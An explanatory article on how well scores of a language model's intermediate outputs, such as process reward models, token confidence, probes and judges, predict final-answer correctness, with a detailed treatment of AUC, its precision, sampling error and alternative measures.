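# How well scores on intermediate outputs predict whether a model's final answer is correct

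## What is scored, and what is the score meant to predict?

A language model's intermediate outputs are what it produces before its final answer, such as calculation steps, drafts, and trial answers it later drops. When the model works as an agent with software tools, they also include each search and command. Researchers score the quality of these outputs because they can do so without knowing the right answer. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several attempts or stop a failing one early, but both uses assume that the scores help predict whether the final answer will be correct.

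Testing that assumption requires many attempts, where an attempt is one complete run of a model on one question. Each attempt is scored without using the reference answer, then marked right or wrong. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means every correct attempt scores higher than every incorrect one.

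### A worked example

A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 18 pens for the office and shares the rest equally among 6 classes. How many pens does each class get? The answer is 7. Here are two attempts, with invented step scores between 0 and 1.

| Step | Attempt A | Score | Attempt B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 pens | 0.95 | 5 × 12 = 60 pens | 0.95 |
| 2 | 60 − 18 = 42 pens left | 0.90 | 60 ÷ 6 = 10 | 0.70 |
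| 3 | 42 ÷ 6 = 7 | 0.80 | Each class gets 10 pens | 0.95 |
| 4 | Each class gets 7 pens | 0.90 | | |
| Final answer | 7 (right) | | 10 (wrong) | |

Attempt B leaves out the office pens at step 2. The score drops there and then recovers, because the last sentence follows from the line before it. The grader gives each attempt a single mark based only on the final answer, so comparing the scores with the marks requires reducing each attempt's three or four step scores to one.

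### Where the scores come from

A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model trained to score the steps of a solution. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines it as a function that takes a solution of *k* steps and returns *k* numbers between 0 and 1. The training labels can come from people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had human labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Human labelling is expensive, so many later groups instead have a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and the label records how often it reaches the right answer.

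In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team ran eight continuations from each step. If two of the eight reach the correct answer, the step's "soft" label is 0.25, while its "hard" label is "correct" because one success is enough. They also tried having another language model check each step. The source of the labels affects what a score means, because human labels record whether a step is correct, while continuation labels reflect whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive step labels without people or continuations. They work with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many subnetworks, and base the labels on how much probability the model puts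 on the subnetworks it selects.

Token confidence needs no second model at all. At every position a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these numbers are a by-product of writing the text. For a question $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the mean log-probability is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the mean entropy is

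$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability depends on the token the model actually wrote, the entropy on how widely the model spread its bets. If two tokens share the probability 0.9 to 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33 (in natural logarithms); an even split gives 0.69. High entropy means doubt, so its sign has to be flipped before it can serve as a quality score. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a variant: they average the log-probabilities of the *k* likeliest tokens and flip the sign, which gives a large number when one token dominates and the rest are negligible.

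Token confidence does not flag errors that a model makes confidently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give the example of a model that confidently but wrongly dates the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942. The model's own entropy is low, so it does not flag the error. They instead have a different model read the answer, and compute perplexity, $\exp(-\bar{\ell})$, from the second model's probabilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, this perplexity had a mean AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy.

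A probe uses the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut long reasoning traces into chunks that each contain a trial answer. They had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, mark each trial answer right or wrong, then trained a small classifier to predict the mark from the last-layer activations at the chunk's last token. In many cases a linear classifier did well enough. The AUC was 0.82 on grade-school word problems for one 8-billion-parameter model, and above 0.9 on the AIME, a competition exam, for a 32-billion-parameter model. These figures are for trial answers within a trace, which may differ from the final answer.

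A judge is a language model that reads an attempt and rates it. The survey by V, Rathee and Anand (2025), *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, distinguishes discriminative verifiers, which output a number directly, from generative ones, which write a critique first; the score can then be the probability the judge puts on a verdict such as "correct". The survey warns that off-the-shelf judges often do worse than fine-tuned ones on reasoning benchmarks. That depends heavily on the judge. When the Qwen team asked for the first faulty step in maths solutions, the reasoning model o1-mini, with nothing but a prompt, reached an average F1 of 87.9, against 78.3 for the best PRM and 61.9 for GPT-4o. (F1 here combines the accuracy on faulty solutions with the accuracy on sound ones.)

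The simplest method is to ask the model itself. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) prompts the model to state its confidence as a percentage between 0 and 100 alongside its final answer, and tells it not to overestimate. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that such stated confidence is often high for wrong answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked less directly, by showing the model its own proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They used the probability the model gave to "(A)" as the score, which they call P(True).

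Scoring by agreement between samples requires several attempts at the same question. If 14 of 20 attempts at the pen problem end in 7, every attempt that answers 7 gets a score of 0.7. The score doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning in an individual trace, and a mistake that the model makes consistently gets a high score.

### From step scores to a trace score

Four rules are common. With step scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, they give the following for the two attempts at the pen problem.

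| Rule | Trace score | Attempt A (right) | Attempt B (wrong) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $r_1 \times \dots \times r_k$ | 0.616 | 0.632 | B |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 0.888 | 0.867 | A |
| Last step | $r_k$ | 0.90 | 0.95 | B |

With the same step scores, two of the rules rank the correct attempt first and the other two rank the wrong one first. The last-step rule fails here because Attempt B's error comes before its last step. The product fails because Attempt A has one more step, and every additional factor below 1 lowers the product. Taking the *k*-th root of the product (the geometric mean) removes this penalty for extra steps and puts A ahead again, 0.886 to 0.858. The mean has a different weakness. Fu and colleagues point out that, when token confidence is averaged, a long run of confident text can hide a short passage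 where the reasoning breaks down. They therefore also score a trace by its least confident window or by its tail.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores, because this equals the probability that every step is correct if the step scores are independent probabilities. They noted that the product is slightly biased against long solutions, but the bias had little effect on their results. When they used the product to choose among 1,860 solutions per problem, they solved 78.2% of their test problems, compared with 77.6% when they used the minimum step score.

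The best rule for combining a PRM's step scores depends partly on how its training labels were made. If the labels came from sampled continuations, each score already estimates how the whole attempt will end, so multiplying the scores counts the same information repeatedly. The Qwen team found that the last step's score worked best for these PRMs, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) also reports that the last step did best for a PRM trained on continuations. The differences are sometimes small. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step and the product had averages within about a point of each other for each model tested.

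*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) isolates the effect of the aggregation rule by keeping the attempts and the scoring model fixed. With one PRM from the Qwen family and 32 attempts per question, product and geometric mean picked different attempts on 216 of 500 questions from MATH, a competition-level benchmark. Yet the product's picks were right on 372 questions and the geometric mean's on 369. This suggests that the rule often changes which attempt ranks first but rarely changes whether its answer is right. Still, an AUC reported for a PRM measures the PRM and the rule together, and the result is hard to reproduce if the report omits the rule.

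### Early verifiers and step supervision

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained some of the first answer verifiers at OpenAI. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so a solution with flawed reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right number. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict this label. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

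Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, instead wanted to find out whether models can assess their own knowledge, as groundwork for more honest systems. Besides P(True), they trained a score called P(IK), for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. It reached an AUC of 0.864 on trivia questions. P(IK) cannot help choose between two attempts at the same question, because both get the same value.

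Lightman and colleagues tested whether reward models choose answers better when trained on step labels than on outcome labels. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The answers chosen by their process reward model (PRM) were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model, which learns only from final answers, and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers repeated the comparison at small scale using the same data for both, and step labels again produced better results.

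Later work has overtaken all of these results. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. By January 2025, the Qwen team had a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 96.7% on GSM8K and 87.1% on MATH with a majority vote over eight attempts. The team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on the faulty-step test, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on Lightman's human labels. Kadavath's numbers come from models without long reasoning training, and the probe study found correctness much easier to read from a reasoning model than from its non-reasoning counterpart. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how PRMs have spread well beyond maths to areas including code, robotics and agents.

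### Association, ranking and reliance

Papers on these scores often switch between three claims that need different evidence: that a score is associated with correctness, that it ranks attempts well, and that it is reliable enough to use as a verifier (a procedure that accepts, rejects or chooses answers).

A score is associated with correctness if correct attempts score higher on average, and with enough data even a minute difference is detectable. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect attempts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are a tenth of a standard deviation apart. With 10,000 attempts in each group, the difference in means is about seven standard errors, which is highly statistically significant, but the AUC is only 0.53. Someone using the score to choose between a correct and an incorrect attempt would pick the correct one about 53%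 of the time, barely better than chance.

A score can rank attempts well, as measured by AUC, and still be a poor verifier. The result depends on how the score is used to choose an answer. In an example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four of five attempts give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The ranking is perfect, but if the procedure adds up the scores for each answer, the wrong one wins by 4 to 2. The result also depends on how common correct attempts are. With a threshold that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones, nine in ten accepted answers are right when half of all attempts are correct, but only about one in twelve is right when one attempt in a hundred is correct.

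The inference also fails in the other direction, since a method can gain accuracy while its score contributes nothing. Fu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME. Single attempts were right 76.9% of the time, and a vote over 512 attempts reached 82.3%, whether or not the votes were weighted by average confidence. Keeping only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings raised accuracy to 87.4%, so the lack of benefit was specific to weighting votes by average confidence.

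To rely on a score, we also need it to be accurate on the questions where it will be used. On material similar to their training data, the probes described above were accurate enough to decide when a model could stop reasoning, which cut token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. But the probe that had an AUC of 0.82 on GSM8K, where it was trained, had an AUC of only 0.56 on a set of logic puzzles.

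## What does an AUC measure, and how precisely is it known?

AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many correct and incorrect attempts we accept as we lower the score threshold. Suppose four correct attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four incorrect attempts score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. At each threshold, we accept every attempt that scores at least that much. The true positive rate is the share of correct attempts we accept, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect attempts we accept.

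| Threshold | Correct attempts that pass | Incorrect attempts that pass | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each row becomes a point on the curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, and straight lines join the points. A worthless score gives a curve close to the diagonal, because correct and incorrect attempts pass at about the same rate. A perfect score gives a curve that goes straight up to the top left corner and then across.

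Each incorrect attempt moves the curve a quarter of the way to the right, so the area consists of four vertical strips. The height of each strip is the share of correct attempts that score higher than that incorrect attempt. The height is 0.5 for the incorrect attempt scored 0.7, 0.75 for the one scored 0.5, and 1 for the one scored 0.2. The incorrect attempt scored 0.4 ties with a correct one, so the top of its strip slopes from 0.75 to 1, with a mean height of 0.875. The AUC is the mean of the four heights, 0.78.

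Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The correct attempts at 0.9 and 0.8 each win all four of their pairs, the one at 0.6 wins three, and the one at 0.4 wins one and ties one. With ties counting half, that makes 12.5 of 16, or 0.78. For $m$ correct attempts with scores $x_i$ and $n$ incorrect attempts with scores $y_j$,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(x_i, y_j), \qquad S(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > y \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } x = y \\ 0 & \text{if } x < y. \end{cases}$$

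The double sum is the Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists. The equivalence holds whatever the shape of the two groups' distributions. In the paper's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The ratings ordered 2,642 of the 2,958 pairs of a normal and an abnormal scan correctly, which is an AUC of 0.893.

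### What leaves the AUC unchanged

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this as one reason the measure is so popular. For example, multiplying an attempt's token probabilities gives the same AUC as adding their logarithms. But dividing that sum by the number of tokens can change the order, and therefore the AUC, because attempts differ in length.

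The proportion of correct attempts doesn't affect the AUC either, because each rate concerns only one of the two groups. If we replace each incorrect attempt in the example with ten copies, the count becomes 125 of 160 pairs, which is still 0.78. In practice, the proportion usually falls because the questions get harder, which may also change the scores within each group and therefore the AUC.

These properties make it easy to compare scores on different scales, but they also mean that the AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every score in the example leaves the AUC at 0.78, even though the original and halved scores cannot both be accurate estimates of the chance of being correct. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration is perfect,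 but its AUC is 0.5. Model B gives its correct answers a confidence of 95% and its wrong answers 60%, and is right 80% of the time. Its average confidence of 88% is too high, but its AUC is 1, which makes it much more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

Real scores can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, as a detector of failures such as sycophancy and leaked private data. The median AUC across benchmarks was about 0.9, but Jev's average probability typically differed from the actual failure rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the obvious threshold of 0.5 was often a bad choice. At that threshold, the median F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was 0.71. Choosing the threshold using ten labelled examples raised the median F1 to 0.79, while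 the AUC stayed the same because the ranking did not change.

### Scores with only two values

Some scores are verdicts, such as a judge model's "correct" or "incorrect". The ROC curve then has a single point between its two ends, and the area under the two lines is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{2}.$$

When a judge gives only pass or fail verdicts, its AUC is one half plus half the difference between the pass rates of correct and incorrect attempts. This follows from comparing each correct attempt with each incorrect one. A pair counts as 1 if only the correct attempt passes, 0 if only the incorrect attempt passes, and one half if both get the same verdict. For example, a judge that passes 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones has an AUC of 0.80.

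Turning a graded score into a verdict usually lowers the AUC because it creates ties. If we record only whether each attempt in the worked example scores at least 0.6, the AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.75. When Guo and colleagues reduced Jev's probabilities over a set of options to the most likely option, the ranking was worse than with a plain yes-or-no probability on 28 benchmarks and better on 2. But a moderately fine scale seems to be enough. On one set of human-labelled answers, rounding Jev's probabilities to nine levels lowered the AUC only from 0.971 to 0.962.

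Ties matter for models that state their confidence in words. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of such statements, on a scale from 0 to 100, fall on three round numbers. If stated confidence has a lower AUC than token probabilities, part of the gap may come from ties.

### Signal detection and confidence in one's own answers

Radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War to describe how well a receiver's operator could tell a signal from noise. Psychologists later adopted it in signal detection theory to study how people detect faint lights and sounds. The theory distinguishes between sensitivity (the ability to tell signal from noise) and the criterion (a person's willingness to report a signal). Two people who hear equally well but differ in how cautiously they report sounds are at different points on the same ROC curve, so the area under the curve measures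 hearing independently of caution.

As Hanley and McNeil recount, Green and Swets showed that the area also equals the success rate in a forced choice, where an observer gets one stimulus with a signal and one without and has to pick the first. The same reasoning links the AUC to the accuracy of choosing between two answers when exactly one is correct. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the AUC depends only on $d'$, the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

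$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76.

Psychologists also use ROC curves to study whether people know when they are right. They call judging one's own answers a "type 2" task and judging the outside world a "type 1" task. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) defines a type 2 hit as high confidence in a correct answer and a type 2 false alarm as high confidence in a wrong one. Varying the level of confidence that counts as high gives the type 2 ROC curve. Fleming and Lau prefer the area under this curve to a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy, because the correlation also shifts with a person's general tendency to report low or high confidence. A language model's AUC for confidence in its own answers is a type 2 AUC. *Beyond Accuracy*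 (2025) distinguishes this from the AUC that machine-learning papers usually report for a classifier, which measures how well the classifier's output separates two kinds of input.

Type 2 AUCs are hard to compare across models because they depend on how well the model, or person, does the task itself. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task. The right answers are correct only by luck, so self-knowledge couldn't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Psychologists correct for this with meta-$d'$, the type 1 sensitivity ($d'$) that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If meta-$d'$ is 70% of the person's actual $d'$, the confidence ratings lose 30% of the evidence available for the decision.

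Cacioli argues that meta-$d'$ does not fit open-ended questions, because a model that writes a free answer makes no two-way choice from which to calculate $d'$. An earlier version of the paper used meta-$d'$, but the current version divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness. This gives the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes. On trivia questions, the share ranged from 15% to 30% for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the models ranked in the same order by this share as by AUC. The base version of Llama 3 had the lowest accuracy (48%) and the highest AUC (0.85), while Gemma 2 had the highest accuracy (63%) and the lowest AUC (0.76), so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more informative confidence. An AUC difference between two models is also harder to interpret than one between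 two scores for the same attempts, because the two models get different questions wrong.

### Other summary measures

Two scores with the same AUC can be useful for different things. Suppose Score P ranks half of the correct attempts above all the incorrect ones, and mixes the other half with the incorrect ones at random. Score Q ranks half of the incorrect attempts below all the correct ones, and mixes the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.75. With Score P, a developer can accept half of the correct attempts without accepting any incorrect ones. With Score Q, a developer can discard half of the incorrect attempts without losing any correct ones, but no threshold accepts only correct attempts. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, recommends looking at measures besides the AUC for this reason.

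Partial AUC measures only the part of the curve that matters for the intended use, such as false positive rates up to 10%. Precision-recall area uses a different curve, which plots precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, against the true positive rate (also called recall). If a fraction $p$ of all attempts is correct, then

$$\text{precision} = \left(1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}\right)^{-1},$$

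where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Unlike the AUC, precision depends on $p$.

| Measure | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 10%, as a share of its maximum | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Precision-recall area when 50% of attempts are correct | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Precision-recall area when 1% of attempts are correct | 0.52 | 0.02 |

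Researchers disagree about whether precision-recall area is a better measure than AUC when one group is rare. The argument for it is that a high AUC can give a false impression of usefulness. In *The precision: recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2015), a biomarker for a disease with 1% prevalence had an AUC above 0.9, but fewer than one in five positive results were right. Its precision-recall area was below 0.2 and followed precision much more closely than the AUC did. *VAE-Inf* (2026) adds that the AUC may barely change even when a model gets much better at finding the rare cases. In simulations with very rare events, *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found AUCs between 0.996 and 1.000 for strong forecasts, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

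McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that precision-recall area is the better measure for imbalanced data. They prove that the two areas weight mistakes differently. When an incorrect attempt ranks just above a correct one, swapping them raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, because it fixes exactly one pair. The same swap raises the precision-recall area more if the two are near the top. Precision-recall area is therefore suitable when only the highest-scoring items matter, for example when a laboratory can test just a few candidate drugs, whether or not good candidates are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommend precision-recall area for imbalanced data in general. Of these, 167 cited no source.

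They also simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, repeatedly choosing the reordering that most improved either AUC or precision-recall area. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by precision-recall area improved it in the 5% group but, in the more realistic of two set-ups, made it worse in the 1% group. Easy questions similarly have more correct attempts than hard ones, so a developer who selects a score by precision-recall area may end up with one that works mainly on easy questions.

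McDermott and colleagues have the better argument about which measure to use for comparing scores, but their critics are right that users need to know the precision. The simplest solution is to report the AUC, the precision at the threshold that will be used, and the share of attempts that were correct. Anyone who reports precision-recall area should also state whether correct attempts or errors count as positives. If a model is right 95% of the time, a random score has a precision-recall area of 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The AUC is the same either way if we also reverse the score. *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric* (Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich, 2019) favours precision-recall area for rare events in ecology, but likewise cautions against comparing its values across datasets.

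Research on abstention, where a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, uses another alternative, the area under the risk-coverage curve. The curve plots the error rate among the answers given against the share of questions answered, and a smaller area is better. A random score produces a flat line at the model's overall error rate, so a more accurate model gets a smaller area even if its confidence is uninformative. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of accuracy from that of confidence. It compares a model trained to abstain with the same model before that training, using a good confidence score to decide which of the earlier model's answers to withhold. When both answered the same share of questions, about 84% to 85% of the answers each withheld would have been wrong. The trained model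 still made fewer errors because it was more accurate before any answers were withheld.

### How large the sampling error is

An AUC from a limited number of attempts would come out somewhat differently with a new sample. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error. For an AUC of $A$ from $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect attempts,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

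$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random correct attempts both outscore the same incorrect one. $Q_2$ approximates the probability that one correct attempt outscores two random incorrect ones. The formula needs both because pairs share attempts, so a single incorrect attempt with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order. The approximations assume a particular shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave similar standard errors.

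With an AUC of 0.75 and 50 attempts in each group, $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643 and the standard error is 0.049. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. If we wrongly treated the 2,500 pairs as independent, the standard error would be 0.009 and the interval would be far too narrow.

The size of the rarer group limits the precision of the estimate, as the formula shows for an AUC of 0.75:

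| Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.049 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.029 |
| 9,950 | 50 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.015 |

Adding 9,000 correct attempts to the second row barely makes the AUC more precise, because we still have scores for only 50 incorrect attempts. A sample of 1,000 attempts, half of them incorrect, gives a much more precise AUC than a sample of 10,000 with 50 incorrect. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations based on health records, where 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt. The reliability of the AUC depended on the number of such cases, not on how rare they were, and with 1,000 of them the bias was close to zero.

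This problem is common with strong models, since a model that answers 97% of 1,000 questions correctly leaves only 30 incorrect attempts. If a model makes no errors, the AUC is undefined because there are no pairs of correct and incorrect attempts to compare. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested five GPT models on 108 trials each. It reported AUCs from 0.64 for GPT-5 nano to 0.92 for GPT-5, but none for GPT-5.5, and concluded that stronger models need a harder benchmark.

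### Several attempts at one question

The Hanley-McNeil formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in this field. Researchers often sample many attempts per question, and attempts at the same question tend to resemble each other. They face the same difficulty and often contain the same mistake. Imagine 100 questions with 20 attempts each, where all the attempts at a question get the same score and the same mark. The 2,000 attempts then contain no more information than 100 would, but the formula gives a standard error less than a quarter of the right size. Real attempts vary more than this, so the error is usually smaller. (Pooling many questions also affects what the AUC measures, since most pairs then compare attempts at different questions.)

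A bootstrap that resamples questions solves the problem. It draws 100 questions at random with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then calculates the AUC from all the attempts at each drawn question. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUCs is the confidence interval. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 resamples and kept together all items from the same source, such as all answers to one forbidden request. Cacioli resampled individual answers, which is fine for the main results because they include each question only once per model.

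The number of questions therefore matters more than the number of attempts. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so even with 512 attempts at each, we learn little about how well a score would work on next year's questions. With so few questions, even the bootstrap interval is only a rough estimate of the uncertainty.

### Comparing two scores

Researchers usually want to know whether one score is better than another. Finding out takes a lot of data if each score is tested on a separate set of attempts. According to Hanley and McNeil, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 565 correct and 565 incorrect attempts per score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80. With 50 of each, their formula implies that the test would miss the difference about five times in six.

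It is much more efficient to apply both scores to the same attempts. If the sample happens to contain some incorrect attempts that look very convincing, both AUCs go down, and the difference between them changes less. With standard errors $\text{SE}_1$ and $\text{SE}_2$ and a correlation $r$ between the two AUCs,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\,\text{SE}_2}.$$

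If two AUCs each have a standard error of 0.05, their difference has a standard error of 0.071 when they come from separate samples, but 0.032 when they come from the same attempts and have a correlation of 0.8. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides a table for estimating this correlation, assuming normal distributions. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) provides a method that doesn't need that assumption. Statistical software such as Stata's *roctab* now uses standard errors from this method by default.

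DeLong's standard method still treats attempts as independent. When there are several attempts per question, it is better to resample questions, calculate both AUCs on each resample and record the difference. Guo and colleagues used this approach to compare Jev with an existing scorer of harmful answers. Jev's AUC was 0.971 and the existing scorer's was 0.929, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.016 to 0.070. The whole interval is above zero, so Jev's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

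### The best of many scores

A team that develops a score usually tries many versions, with different prompts, aggregation rules or layers for a probe. The version with the highest AUC probably leads partly by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 scores, each with a true AUC of 0.5, on 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts. Each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.058. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured AUCs will average about 0.61. Versions of the same score usually have correlated errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

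To avoid this inflation, researchers can choose the version on one set of items and measure its AUC on another. All attempts at an item have to go in the same set, because otherwise the test set contains near copies of the data used to choose the version. Guo and colleagues had between 15 and 40 ways of questioning Jev on each benchmark. They picked the best one on half of the items, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Tailoring the questions to each benchmark raised the AUC by a median of 0.006 over a generic question. Choosing and testing on the same items would have overstated the AUC of the tailored questions by 0.008, more than the gain itself.

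The 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.004 to 0.015. This includes zero, so tailored wording may or may not help, but any typical gain is probably below 0.015. A small study with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14 would also find "no significant difference", but a large gain would still be possible.

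## What do the score distributions show that the AUC does not?

The AUC averages over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, so it doesn't show at which scores the two groups overlap. We can see the overlap by plotting both groups' scores on the same axis.

### Plotting the two groups

A histogram divides the score scale into bins and counts the attempts in each. Scores of 0.91 and 0.99 end up in the same bar if there are ten bins between 0 and 1, but with a thousand bins most bars are nearly empty and the shape of the distribution is hard to see.

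When the groups differ in size, the same data can look very different depending on whether we plot counts or shares of each group. Suppose 900 attempts are correct and 100 are incorrect, and one bin contains 20% of the correct attempts and 40% of the incorrect ones. The incorrect bar is twice as tall if we plot shares, but the correct bar is more than four times as tall if we plot counts, at 180 to 40. Shares make it easier to compare the shapes of the two distributions, while counts are better for judging an individual attempt, because we can use them to calculate that 82% of the attempts in this bin are correct.

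A density curve replaces the bars with a smooth line. The usual method places a small bell curve $K$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ scores $x_i$ and averages them:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

A small $h$ gives a bumpy curve, and a large $h$ can merge two peaks or turn a spike at a single value into a broad hill. Smoothing can also extend the curve beyond 1, the highest possible score. Each curve has an area of 1, so a curve based on 30 attempts looks as reliable as one based on 3,000.

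A cumulative curve shows, at each score, the share of a group that scores lower, and it needs no bins or smoothing. In the earlier example with eight attempts, a quarter of the correct attempts and three quarters of the incorrect ones score below 0.6. The vertical distance between the two curves, here 0.5, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at that threshold.

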